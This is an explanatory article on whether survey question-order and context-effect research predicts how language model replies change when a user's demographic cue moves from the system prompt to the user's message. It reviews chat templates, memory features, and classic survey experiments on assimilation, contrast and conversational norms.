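# Do survey question-order effects predict how the placement of demographic information changes language model outputs?

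## Survey context, system prompts and what it would mean for one to predict the other

A context effect occurs when something that comes before a question changes the answer to it, even though the question's wording stays the same. Survey researchers have documented such effects in people since the 1940s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show what looks like a similar effect when a fact about the user, such as religion or race, moves from the instructions a company has written for the model to the message the user types. Their answers can change as a result. If the survey findings predicted these changes, anyone auditing a chatbot could draw on the existing questionnaire experiments. Whether they do depends partly on how a chat model processes text and partly on how strictly "predict" is defined.

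### Context effects and the split ballot

In December 2008, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just been asked whether they approved of George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not been asked about Bush first.

Comparisons like this rely on the split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster randomly divides one sample into halves and asks each half the same questions in a different order. Random assignment should make the halves match in age, party and everything else, within sampling error, so a gap much larger than that error must come from the order. With 700 people in each half, for example, the standard error of the difference between 88% and 78% is about two percentage points, so chance would almost never produce a ten-point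 gap. Because no respondent answers in both orders, the experiment measures the shift in the group but can't show which respondents' answers changed.

Survey researchers call this a question-order effect. Shuffling the answer options within a single question can also change answers, but that is a response-order effect. In the Bush case, question order affected answers about the country, while approval of the president stayed about the same whichever question came first. The effect was smaller in December 2004, when the public was happier with both Bush and the country. Asking about Bush first raised dissatisfaction from 51% to 57% that month, an increase of six points instead of ten.

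The terms for the direction of such a shift are used inconsistently, so anyone checking a predicted direction has to define them first. Assimilation usually means that a judgment moves towards the earlier content, and contrast means that it moves away. By that definition, the 2008 result looks like assimilation, since people judged the country more negatively after being reminded of an unpopular president. Pew Research Center calls the result a contrast effect because it uses that term for any question order that makes the answers to two questions differ more.

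Survey researchers explain these shifts by accessibility and conversational norms. Accessibility is how easily a piece of information comes to mind when someone forms a judgment. Conversational norms are the shared expectations that speakers will be relevant and informative and will not repeat themselves.

### What a chat model receives

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, which is text that the developer or deployer sets, marks with the system role and places before the conversation. Users rarely see it. Their own messages are user turns, which are marked with a different role.

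The separation is less solid than it sounds. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", the words and word fragments that a model processes. A chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence, adding special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and who sent it. Templates differ even between models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's puts a marker naming the speaker before each message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

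Take a user who asks about painkillers, and a system prompt that mentions the user's former job. In the layout that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents, with the special tokens put into words, the model receives this:

> *(system message opens)* You are a helpful assistant. The user is a retired nurse. *(message ends) (user message opens)* Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee? *(message ends) (assistant message opens)*

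The model then continues the string, and the continuation is the reply. Now the user supplies the fact instead:

> *(system message opens)* You are a helpful assistant. *(message ends) (user message opens)* I am a retired nurse. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee? *(message ends) (assistant message opens)*

Moving the demographic cue from the system prompt to the user's message changes much more than its position. The cue now comes later in the string and is right next to the question, whereas two markers separated them before. In a long conversation, a cue in the system prompt would be much further from the question, because the system prompt stays at the top while turns accumulate below it. The cue's role marker also changes from system to user, and its grammatical person changes from third to first. The speaker is now a person describing themselves instead of a developer describing someone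 else. The user's message, previously just a question, now includes background, which a human listener would take as a hint about the kind of answer wanted.

A placement effect is the difference in output when the same demographic cue moves between the system prompt and the user turn and nothing else changes. The nurse example doesn't meet this standard, which is hard to meet without odd wording. "I am a retired nurse", alone in a system prompt, could describe the developer or even the assistant, and "The user is a retired nurse" is a strange thing for a user to type. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two placements across six commercial models, but changed the wording along with the placement.

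Everything ends up in one string, and Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of the same guide, notes that language models have no intrinsic special handling for roles. Any difference the role marker makes is therefore learned in training, and developers train for one on purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command" in which the company's own rules outrank a developer's instructions, which in turn outrank a user's. That ranking is for conflicts between instructions, but "The user is a retired nurse" is a statement of fact and conflicts with nothing. The chain of command therefore gives no clear guidance on how much more the statement should count under one role than under another.

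The "system" role also differs between models. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models split the usual system role into a "system" message, which holds technical settings such as reasoning effort, and a separate "developer" role. Moving a cue "into the system prompt" may therefore mean slightly different things for different models.

### Talking to a nurse, or being one

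An audience prompt, such as "The user is a retired nurse", tells the model whom it is talking to. A role prompt, such as "You are a retired nurse", assigns an identity to the model. Developers combine the two freely. An example in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the model as a math tutor and the user as a 9th grade algebra student in one sentence.

The two kinds of prompt call for different behaviour. A model in the role of a Christian should presumably answer a question about prayer as a Christian might, while a model talking to a Christian could reasonably change its examples, its tone or nothing at all. The role prompt also resembles a survey, where a respondent who has just reported being a Christian then answers as one. In an audience prompt the identity is the asker's, so the closer human parallel is a person who adjusts an answer to suit the listener.

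*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared role prompts, which assign the model a social role, with audience prompts, which assign that role to the person it is addressing. The study used 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", and tested four families of open models on 2,410 multiple-choice factual questions. Audience prompts produced significantly more accurate answers than role prompts, though the difference was small, and no role of either kind reliably beat a prompt with no role. The result mainly shows that the two framings are not interchangeable even on factual questions, where identity ought to be irrelevant. The gap would probably be larger for opinion or tone.

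*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which studies simulated respondents, distinguishes three further formats: a direct one ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview, in which the persona states a gender or ethnicity in reply to an interviewer's question. In all of them the model answers as the persona or about it, rather than replying to it.

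A study that sets out to measure audience effects can also pick up some role effects. Neumann and colleagues used audience prompts, but some replies, mostly from smaller models, opened with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition", where the model wrote as if the user's identity were its own.

### How demographic cues get into system prompts

The most direct way for demographic information to enter a system prompt is for the deployer to write it there. Many of the real system prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) give the model a role, such as a senior software developer or a character with a personality. A deployer that knows who its customers are, such as a school or a clinic, could reasonably add a line about them.

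Users can also supply cues through settings that add text to the system messages. ChatGPT's custom instructions, for example, let people write a short profile of themselves. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how users' names affect replies, describes how the model received this profile. A general system message came first, followed by a second system message containing the profile, and then the user's first message. The profiles in the study were in the first person, for example "My name is Ashley", so the user's own words appeared in a system message. In the nurse example, by contrast, the cue's grammatical person changed along with its placement.

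The text around the profile also matters. It included a statement that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and an instruction to acknowledge the profile only when a request related to it directly. A deployer who writes "You are talking to a Christian" and adds an instruction to respect that identity puts a cue under the same marker, but encourages the model to take the identity into account.

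Saved memory is the third route, and probably the one people notice least. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison (2024) found that the feature worked at launch through a tool described in the system prompt, and that saved notes appeared in the context of later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues report that the most common note gave the user's name in the third person. They measured harmful gender stereotyping with names in memory and again with names in custom instructions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.97, so the pattern of bias associated with names was similar for both mechanisms. Neither condition put the name in the user's own message, so the correlation doesn't show what effect moving it there would have.

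*AUGUSTUS* (2025) is more explicit. Its agent instructions keep a block of key facts about the user in the initial system instructions, so these facts are always in the model's context.

Memory can also turn a remark in a user turn into background text in a later conversation, without anybody deciding to move it. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers built political personas by chatting with ChatGPT until it saved the views they stated. It took eight prompts to get ChatGPT to save one set of statements about abortion, while "I support DEI programs" was saved at the first attempt.

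Companies do filter which personal details reach the model. Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers and free users, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the subjects it leaves out unless the user opts in. That setting dates from August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists professional context among the things Claude remembers. Under the default settings, memory would probably include the retired nurse's occupation but would exclude the Christian's religion. Anthropic describes what the feature stores, but not where in the prompt the stored text goes.

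### Four levels of prediction

Suppose we measure the share of replies that include advice to see a doctor about the knee. Call this share *S* when the cue is in the system prompt and *U* when it is in the user turn. The placement effect is *D* = *S* − *U*. If *S* is 40% and *U* is 30%, *D* is ten percentage points. Survey research could predict *D* at four levels.

| Level | What survey research would have to get right |
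|---|---|
| Existence | *D* differs from zero by more than run-to-run noise |
| Direction | Whether *D* is positive or negative |
| Size | How many points *D* amounts to, or at least which questions show a larger *D* than others |
| Mechanism | Why *D* arises, and so what would make it grow, shrink or vanish |

Success at the first level is easy because models react to many changes that have nothing to do with any theory of human respondents. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asks for five projects on "ECE". ChatGPT suggested education or engineering projects in proportions that depended on whether the user's name was typically male or female. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. If changing one word can remove an effect, moving a whole sentence across a role boundary will very often create one, whatever the reason.

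Finding a placement effect is weak evidence that placement effects and question-order effects share a mechanism. Suppose someone gives a shared mechanism a 20% chance, and expects a placement effect to appear 95% of the time if the mechanism is shared and 90% of the time if it isn't. Finding one should raise their estimate only to about 21%. Finding none should lower it to about 11%, provided the model was capable of showing an effect. A saturated model, which gives the same answer on practically every run, can't show one.

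Predicting direction is a harder test, since a guesser would get the sign right half the time and would get ten independent questions all right only once in 1,024 tries. But passing it would distinguish survey theory only from guessing, not from other explanations. If the replies lean towards the views people associate with the user's group when the cue is in the system prompt, accessibility could be the cause, but so could instruction-following, if training has made the model treat anything under the system marker as an instruction to act on. Both explanations predict the correct sign, and predicting the correct size would not necessarily distinguish them either, since two different causes could each produce a ten-point shift.

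To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to make a change for which they predict different results. If the nurse cue works because it is recent, putting a few paragraphs of unrelated text between it and the question should weaken it, whichever role marker it appears under. If it works because of the system role's authority, the unrelated text should matter much less, and changing only the role marker should have a large effect.

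## How survey researchers explain context effects, and what their theories predict here

Survey researchers once assumed that people already have opinions and only need to look inward to report them. They attributed wrong answers to respondents lying, usually to make a good impression. Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, point out that this doesn't explain question-order effects, because swapping two questions gives hardly anyone a new reason to lie. Later theories assume that people work out many of their answers on the spot, so earlier questions can affect those answers.

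### Four steps to an answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to form a judgment, and turn that judgment into one of the available answers. They argue that earlier questions can affect every step.

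Strack and Schwarz describe an experiment in which an earlier question changed how people interpreted a later one. German university students gave their opinion of an "educational contribution" that did not exist. Those who had just estimated the tuition fees that American students pay took the contribution to be money that students would have to pay. Those who had just estimated the financial support that Sweden gives its students assumed that students would receive the money, and they liked the idea more. Nobody could have held an opinion on a fictitious policy beforehand, so the earlier question must have given the term a meaning instead of shifting an existing view.

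Many respondents also retrieve only a sample of their beliefs about an issue, according to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, a study that interviewed people twice by telephone about issues such as abortion and welfare spending. That sample overrepresents the most accessible beliefs, and earlier questions on related topics change which beliefs are most accessible.

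An example from Bless and Schwarz (2010), *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, illustrates the other two steps. Someone rates the weather in Hawaii and then the weather in the Midwest. The comparison with Hawaii changes the person's judgment of the Midwest, which now seems to deserve a 3. The person may then suspect that the comparison lowered the score and report a 5 instead, without changing the underlying judgment.

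A demographic cue could affect the answer at any of these steps. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to recommend a good school, and the system prompt mentions that the parent is Christian. The chatbot might take "good" to include religious teaching, come up with church schools first, or give them more weight when ranking the options. It might also recommend the same schools as it would without the cue but describe them differently. If church schools top the list, we can't tell from the list alone which step was responsible.

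### Accessibility

People rarely search their memories for everything relevant to a question. They stop once they have enough to feel reasonably sure, so whatever comes to mind first strongly influences their answer. Some information is nearly always accessible, such as the price of food to someone on a tight budget. Other information is accessible only because something, often an earlier question, has just brought it to mind.

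According to the set-size principle, any one piece of information has less influence on a judgment when more other information goes into it. Bless and Schwarz infer that a reminder should matter less to people who already have plenty of relevant information in mind. They cite an election study in which earlier questions had less influence on political judgments as the election came closer, presumably because the campaign had given voters more to draw on.

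One famous demonstration of accessibility has not held up. In 1979, the psychologists Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer found that people exposed to material about hostility then saw more hostility in a man's behaviour. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (2018), a multi-laboratory study, found a shift in the predicted direction on one outcome, but concluded that current methods don't produce an effect that researchers can routinely detect. Survey questions are probably stronger reminders, because respondents have to think about a topic to answer, but the failure is still a reason not to treat accessibility as settled.

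Even where accessibility operates, it doesn't determine the direction of the effect. *Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) describes an experiment in which thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowered Germans' trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in every individual politician the researchers asked about.

### Inclusion and exclusion

Schwarz and Bless (1991) proposed the inclusion/exclusion model in *Constructing reality and its alternatives* to explain results like these. To evaluate something, people need a mental picture of it (the target) and a standard to compare it with. Information that people include in the picture of the target produces assimilation. Information that they exclude produces contrast, either because the picture now lacks that information or because the information becomes part of the standard. A disgraced politician belongs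 to the group "politicians", so including him makes the group look worse. When people judge another individual politician, he can only serve as a comparison, which usually makes the other politician look more trustworthy.

This example is weak because the target changes along with the direction. Bless and Schwarz removed that problem with an experiment about Richard von Weizsäcker, a highly respected President of Germany. He had long been a member of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), but a German president is supposed to stand above party politics. They asked some participants which party he had belonged to for more than 20 years, and others which office set him apart from party politics. Either question would bring Weizsäcker to mind, but participants rated the CDU more favourably after the question about his party than after the one about his office.

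According to Schwarz and Bless, the question about Weizsäcker's office lowered ratings of the CDU without affecting ratings of other parties. If participants had used him as a standard of comparison, their ratings of the other parties should have fallen too. Participants seem instead to have subtracted him from their picture of the CDU.

People may exclude information because it does not describe the target, because it repeats something they have already said, or because they suspect that it came to mind for an irrelevant reason. Bless and Schwarz describe an experiment in which participants learned a list of words that suggested character traits and then formed an impression of a stranger. Their impressions normally moved towards the traits. When the researchers asked them to list the words before forming an impression, their impressions moved away from the traits, apparently because they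 overcorrected for the words' influence.

A demographic cue is at least as conspicuous as that word list, but conspicuousness alone shouldn't lead to contrast. Survey respondents usually know what the previous question was about and don't correct for it, because people expect what comes earlier in a conversation to bear on what comes later. They correct for it when they regard its influence as unwanted. A system prompt that mentions the user's religion and then tells the model not to be swayed by it would therefore be more likely to cause overcorrection than one that only mentions it.

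The inclusion/exclusion model predicts that a cue about group membership will produce assimilation if the target belongs to the group. Bless and Schwarz treat stereotyping as an example. People who learn that someone is a politician add their beliefs about politicians to their picture of that person, and they add more when they know less about the individual. The prediction is easy to apply when a user asks a chatbot "What would I enjoy reading?", because the user is the target. The target is less clear when a retired nurse asks about taking ibuprofen for knee pain. It could be the drug, the knee or the nurse's ability to judge the risks, and the cue has different implications for each.

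Anyone using the model to predict a direction therefore has to specify the target beforehand. Bless and Schwarz maintain that anything that affects how people categorise information can determine the direction of a context effect, and very small changes can do that. In one experiment, first-year students recalled a good or bad event from the last two years and then rated their current lives. Good memories raised the ratings. When the instructions added that the last two years meant the time before they came to university, good memories lowered the ratings, because the added words put those events in a different period of life. Researchers can use a theory this sensitive to categories to explain almost any result afterwards, so it is only informative about chatbots if they make the prediction first.

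### Questions as conversation

Respondents also treat a questionnaire as one side of a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that speakers normally cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Haviland described one consequence, the given-new contract, under which each contribution builds on what the listener already knows and adds to it.

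Strack and Schwarz illustrate this with a man who hears "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" He has just reported on his wife, so he will probably talk about the rest of the family. If someone had asked about his family first, his answer would have included his wife.

Respondents look for relevance even in parts of a questionnaire that have nothing to do with the questions. In a study by Ara Norenzayan and Schwarz, participants read newspaper reports of mass murders and explained why the murders had happened. They gave more weight to personality when their questionnaire carried the letterhead of an "Institute for Personality Research", and more weight to social circumstances when the letterhead named an "Institute for Social Research".

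The letterhead study is probably a better human parallel to an audience prompt than most question-order experiments, because the letterhead describes the person asking rather than the person answering. Like a system prompt, it also comes before the question and is separate from it. Participants apparently used it to judge what this particular researcher would find informative. A chatbot that leaves out the basics when talking to a nurse would be doing much the same thing.

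The norm against repetition can counteract the effect of accessibility. In a study by Victor Ottati and colleagues, respondents answered a question about free speech for a specific group and later one about free speech in general. When other questions separated the two, respondents who had been asked about a well-liked group, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, were more favourable to free speech in general than those who had been asked about the American Nazi Party. When the two questions were adjacent, the pattern reversed. Strack and Schwarz argue that respondents saw adjacent questions as part of the same exchange and avoided giving the same information twice. Accessibility alone should have made the original pattern stronger when the questions were adjacent.

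### Marriage and life as a whole

In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai published an experiment that tested the two explanations against each other more directly. They asked German adults with a spouse or partner how satisfied they were with the relationship and with life in general, and varied the order of the questions and how they were introduced. Bless and Schwarz report the following correlations between the two answers, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

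| How the questions appeared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Life first, then marriage | .32 |
| Marriage first, then life | .67 |
| Marriage first, then life, after an introduction announcing both | .18 |
| Marriage first, then life "aside from your marriage" | .20 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. Marital satisfaction accounted for about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction when the life question came first, and about 45% when the marriage question came first. Accessibility explains this increase well. Respondents who had just thought about their marriages relied on them more when judging their lives, so happily married people reported more satisfaction with life and unhappily married people reported less. When questions about work and leisure also came before the life question, the correlation was only .43 (about 18%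 of the variation), as the set-size principle predicts.

Accessibility can't explain why the correlation fell to .18 after the joint introduction. These respondents had also just answered the marriage question, and the introduction had mentioned marriage too, so marriage should have been at least as accessible as before. The life question had not changed, but the introduction presented the two questions as a pair, and respondents seem to have taken "life in general" to mean the rest of their lives, much as the man with the wife and family would. The last condition supports this reading, because the correlation was almost the same when the researchers explicitly asked people to leave their marriage out. On average, unhappily married people also reported higher life satisfaction after the joint introduction than without it, while happily married people reported lower satisfaction.

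Schwarz later found that drawing a box around both questions on a paper questionnaire could have the same effect as the introduction. The correlation was .59 when each question had its own box and .24 when they shared one.

Some people seem to apply the norm without that prompting. Susanne Haberstroh and colleagues asked German and Chinese students how satisfied they were with their studies and with their lives, without introducing the two questions together. Putting the academic question first raised the correlation between the answers from .53 to .78 among the German students but lowered it from .50 to .36 among the Chinese students. The researchers attribute the difference to people paying closer attention to conversational context in cultures that emphasise interdependence.

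The basic order effect has since failed to replicate. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the 1991 comparison in *Many Labs 2*, a project on how well findings hold up across samples and settings. According to FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an atlas of replications, the effect was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to −0.02), much smaller than the original 0.48 and slightly in the opposite direction.

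The original 0.48 is the difference between .67 and .32 after a standard transformation that makes correlations comparable, so the replication appears to concern question order alone and not the joint introduction. But the introduction is interesting mainly because it undoes the jump to .67, and if the jump doesn't occur, the introduction has little to undo. Opposite effects in different populations may have cancelled out, as the German and Chinese results would suggest, but then the theory would need to predict the direction of the effect in each population. The studies with boxes, Chinese students and free speech are all consistent with the 1991 experiment, but Schwarz was an author of all of them.

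The reversal is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test on language models than as an established fact about people.

### Predictions for a demographic cue

None of these experiments involved a language model. The predictions in the table below are based on the theories but are original to this reference. They assume, for the sake of the test, that a model behaves as if it had accessible information and followed conversational norms.

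"More effect" in the table means a larger change from the replies the model gives with no demographic cue. The experiment therefore needs a third condition that omits demographic information, besides the two that put it in the system prompt or the user turn.

| Prediction | Theory | System prompt compared with user turn | Opposing prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearer cue acts more strongly | Accessibility | More effect in a user turn next to the question, with a wider gap as a conversation grows and the system prompt gets further away | The norm against repetition: a cue next to the question may have less effect, or the opposite one |
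| Effects stay with related topics | Accessibility, limited to information that bears on the question | A user's religion changes advice about prayer but not about spreadsheets, so moving it matters little for spreadsheets | The norm of relevance: a user who brings up religion while asking about a spreadsheet must have a reason, so the user turn may have an effect |
| Ambiguous targets move most | Interpretation | Larger effects in both places on "What should I read?" than on a question with one clear answer, leaving more room for a placement effect | None obvious |
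| Listeners treat a cue that a speaker volunteers as relevant | The norm of relevance | More effect in the user turn if the system prompt counts only as background; about the same if the developer counts as a speaker too | Accessibility: the speaker's identity makes no difference at equal distance |
| Listeners may discount a cue in the same conversational unit as the question, because it has already come up | The given-new contract | Less effect in the user turn than in the system prompt, possibly in the opposite direction | Accessibility: more effect in the user turn |

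Some direct evidence from people supports the prediction about related topics. Schwarz and two colleagues asked participants how typically German certain drinks were, including wine and coffee. Participants rated these drinks as less typically German after estimating how often Germans drink beer than after estimating how often they drink vodka. Estimating the calories in beer or vodka had no such effect, even though it would also have brought the drinks to mind. Bless and Schwarz conclude that the earlier information had to be relevant to the quality people were judging. Similarly, demographic information may not affect a chatbot's answer just because it shares a subject with the question. A user's religion might affect which funeral reading a chatbot recommends without affecting its estimate of what the funeral will cost.

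When the cue is in the user's message, the conversational norm of relevance is a reason to use it, while another norm, the given-new contract, is a reason not to repeat it. The survey experiments suggest choosing between them by checking whether the answer would overlap with the cue. A report on life as a whole can repeat a report on marriage, because marriage is part of life. An answer about ibuprofen doesn't repeat the fact that the user is a nurse, so relevance should take priority there. But if a user writes "I am a Christian. What matters most to me?", the reply "your faith" mostly repeats the cue, so a cooperative speaker would look for a different answer.

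Even with overlap, the comparison is loose. In the 1991 experiment, the same person reported on the marriage and then on life, and avoided repeating their own words. In a chat, the user supplies the cue and the model supplies the answer. Users know their own religion wherever the cue appears, but placement changes whether they know that the chatbot has this information. Someone who typed "I am a Christian" knows that it does, whereas someone whose religion appears only in a hidden system prompt may not. A cooperative speaker would have less reason to leave the fact unsaid when it appears only in the system prompt.

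Accessibility and discounting can predict placement effects with opposite signs, as the nurse example shows. Suppose half of the replies advise seeing a doctor when the model has no cue. In the example, that share was 40% with the cue in the system prompt and 30% with it in the user turn. The cue therefore lowered the share by 10 points in the system prompt and by 20 points in the user turn, where it was next to the question, as accessibility predicts. The placement effect *D*, the system prompt share minus the user turn share, is plus 10 points. If the model discounted the cue in the user turn completely, the share there would stay at 50%, and *D* would be minus 10 points. If it overcorrected and the share rose to 55%, *D* would be minus 15 points.

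These signs assume that the cue lowers the share. If the cue raised it, accessibility would predict a negative *D* and discounting a positive one. So the rule that a nearer cue has a stronger effect can't predict the sign of *D* unless the direction of the cue's effect is already known.

Putting unrelated text between the cue and the question, as suggested earlier, is a cleaner test because the cue can stay in the user's message throughout. If the accessibility account is right, the model's replies should move steadily back towards its no-cue replies as that text gets longer. If the free-speech results carry over, a cue that overlaps with the answer should have little effect, or shift replies away from the cue, when it is right next to the question, and should produce assimilation once the unrelated text separates them. An effect that first grows with distance would be hard to explain by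 accessibility alone.

All of these theories would have difficulty explaining a large effect that depended on the role marker regardless of distance, topic or overlap. They allow for respondents to care who is asking and why, but they include no equivalent of a developer whose instructions take priority over the user's.

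## What question-order experiments on people have found

Survey researchers have run question-order experiments for about eighty years, often on national samples. They are fairly good at predicting which pairs of questions will affect each other, worse at predicting the direction of the effect, and worse still at predicting its size. If theories of assimilation and contrast often fail to predict how people respond, there is little reason to trust them to predict how language models respond.

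### Fairness between rivals

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Survey researchers attribute the 36-point difference to a norm of evenhandedness, which makes people who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters reluctant to turn Russian ones away.

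A 1947 Gallup poll on election spending found a smaller effect of the same kind. Support for letting businesses spend money to help elect or defeat candidates was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it followed the same question about labor unions. Support for letting unions do so was 23% when the union question came first and 16% when it came second.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the election-spending experiment in ten countries between 2013 and 2015. They reasoned that evenhandedness can change answers only where people would otherwise favour one group over the other. In seven of their eleven samples, answers to whichever question came first showed such a preference. In six of those seven, support for the less popular group rose by four to six points when the question about it came second.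 In the four samples without a preference, order made no significant difference. Their prediction therefore held in every sample except Iceland's.

The rule was less accurate for the more popular group, whose support should fall when the question about it comes second. Support fell significantly only in the United States and Canada. In Iceland, where people preferred businesses to unions, support for businesses rose by four points when the question about unions came first, the opposite of what evenhandedness predicts.

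The size of an effect is even harder to predict. The American effect on support for businesses was ten points in 1947 and five in 2014. In November 2008, just after Barack Obama's election, Pew Research Center asked whether each party's leaders should work with the other side. When the question about Republican leaders came first, 66% said they should work with Obama, compared with 81% when it followed the question about Democratic leaders. Support for Democratic leaders working with Republicans fell from 82% when that question came first to 71% when it came second. The same norm probably explains both results, but the 15-point rise is three times the effect that Stark and colleagues found for American businesses.

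Researchers had also expected education to matter, because a well-educated respondent might think of fairness while answering the first question, which would leave less for the second question to change. Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests of whether education altered the election-spending effect, and two were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Culture did seem to matter. Earlier research had suggested that the fairness norm is stronger in Asian countries, but the effect on support for businesses was larger in more individualistic countries (a correlation of .82, from only eight countries).

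### Two questions about abortion

In a 1979 experiment by the survey methodologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 60.7% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when they were asked this question first. When it followed a question about abortion in cases where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% said so. Answers to the question about a defect hardly changed, with 84% support when it came first and 83% when it came second.

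One explanation is subtraction, in which people who have just answered the question about birth defects assume that the next question is about women who want an abortion for other reasons, and find those reasons less convincing. Another explanation is contrast, since not wanting more children may look like a weak reason next to a serious defect.

Two findings are hard to explain by subtraction. In a later study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, the survey researcher Tom W. Smith split respondents by their answer to the question about a defect. Support for the married woman fell by 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for a defect and among people who rejected it, though the second group had no acceptable reason to subtract. Smith suggests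 that the question about a defect may instead make the question about the married woman sound as if it rules out every special circumstance.

Stark and colleagues asked the abortion questions in 14 samples from 12 countries. Both subtraction and contrast require people to find a birth defect the more convincing reason, and they did in 11 samples. The effect appeared in ten of those, counting one of the two American samples, where it was only 5.5 points and just short of significance. It was absent in Japan, where the gap between the two reasons was widest. It also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people found the two reasons equally acceptable, so neither explanation can account for it there. Predicting an effect in every sample would have been correct for 13 of the 14, while predicting one only where people found a birth defect more convincing would have been correct for ten.

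The effect ranged from three points in Sweden to 21 in Germany. Education again made no consistent difference, though better-educated people seemed slightly less affected in an analysis that pooled all the samples. Order changed the level of support much more than it changed the ranking of countries. For each of the four questions about abortion and election spending, countries' levels of support when the question came first correlated at .91 or higher with their levels when it came second.

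### The earlier answer often matters more than the topic

Smith split respondents by their answer to the earlier question, which was unusual at the time. Most researchers compared only the overall percentages for each order, which assumes that an earlier question affects everyone alike. In eight of the ten examples Smith examined, the effect appeared only among people who had given particular answers to the earlier question, or was much stronger among them.

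In one experiment, among people who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, 12% expressed great confidence in major companies when questions about such grievances came first, compared with 23% when they came later. Among those who disagreed, the figure was 39% in both orders. The effect seemed to reverse among the least aggrieved, who expressed more confidence after the grievance questions, but that group contained only 108 people.

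A later run of the reporters experiment showed the same pattern. Calculated from Smith's counts, support for admitting Communist reporters was 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second (the column labels in his table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow his text). In both orders, nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters also wanted Russia to admit American ones. Among those who would keep Communist reporters out, 22% wanted Russia to admit American reporters when the Communist question came first, compared with 40% when it came second. This comparison is imperfect because question order also affects who is in this group.

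A demographic cue resembles an earlier answer more than an earlier question. "I am a Christian" raises the topic of religion and also identifies the user's religion. If Smith's pattern holds for language models, an experiment that averages over Christian and atheist users could find no placement effect, because the changes in the replies to each group could cancel out.

### Clinton, Gore and three other pairs

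On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice president, were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing the ratings each received first, and three points when comparing the ratings each received second.

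Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, compared this poll with three others in which question order changed the answers differently. The percentages below exclude people who gave neither of the two main answers, so the figures for Clinton and Gore differ slightly from those above.

| Pair and question | When asked first | When asked second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore: honest and trustworthy? (1997) | 53% and 76% | 59% and 67% | Closer together |
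| Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole: honest and trustworthy? (1995) | 48% and 69% | 41% and 71% | Further apart |
| Do many or almost all white people dislike black people, and the reverse? (1996) | 42% and 46% | 54% and 56% | Both higher |
| Should the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? (1999) | 66% and 48% | 54% and 36% | Both lower |

The contrast between the top two rows suggests that the direction of an order effect is hard to predict. The same pollster used the same wording for both pairs, and each pair consisted of two leading politicians from one party. Moore attributes the contrast to people seeing Clinton and Gore as very similar. That may well be right, but Gingrich and Dole, the Republican leaders in the House and the Senate, could have looked like a natural pair too. The evidence for a difference is also not overwhelming, since Gingrich's seven-point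 fall is only about twice its standard error.

### The QQ equality

One regularity does hold across several of these patterns. It concerns how often people give different answers to the two questions, such as yes for Clinton and no for Gore. Write *p*(*AyBn*) for the probability of answering yes to question *A* and then no to question *B*, with the letters in the order of asking. The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is

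*p*(*AyBn*) + *p*(*AnBy*) = *p*(*ByAn*) + *p*(*BnAy*)

The chance that the two answers disagree is the same in both question orders, even if the percentage of people saying yes to each question changes.

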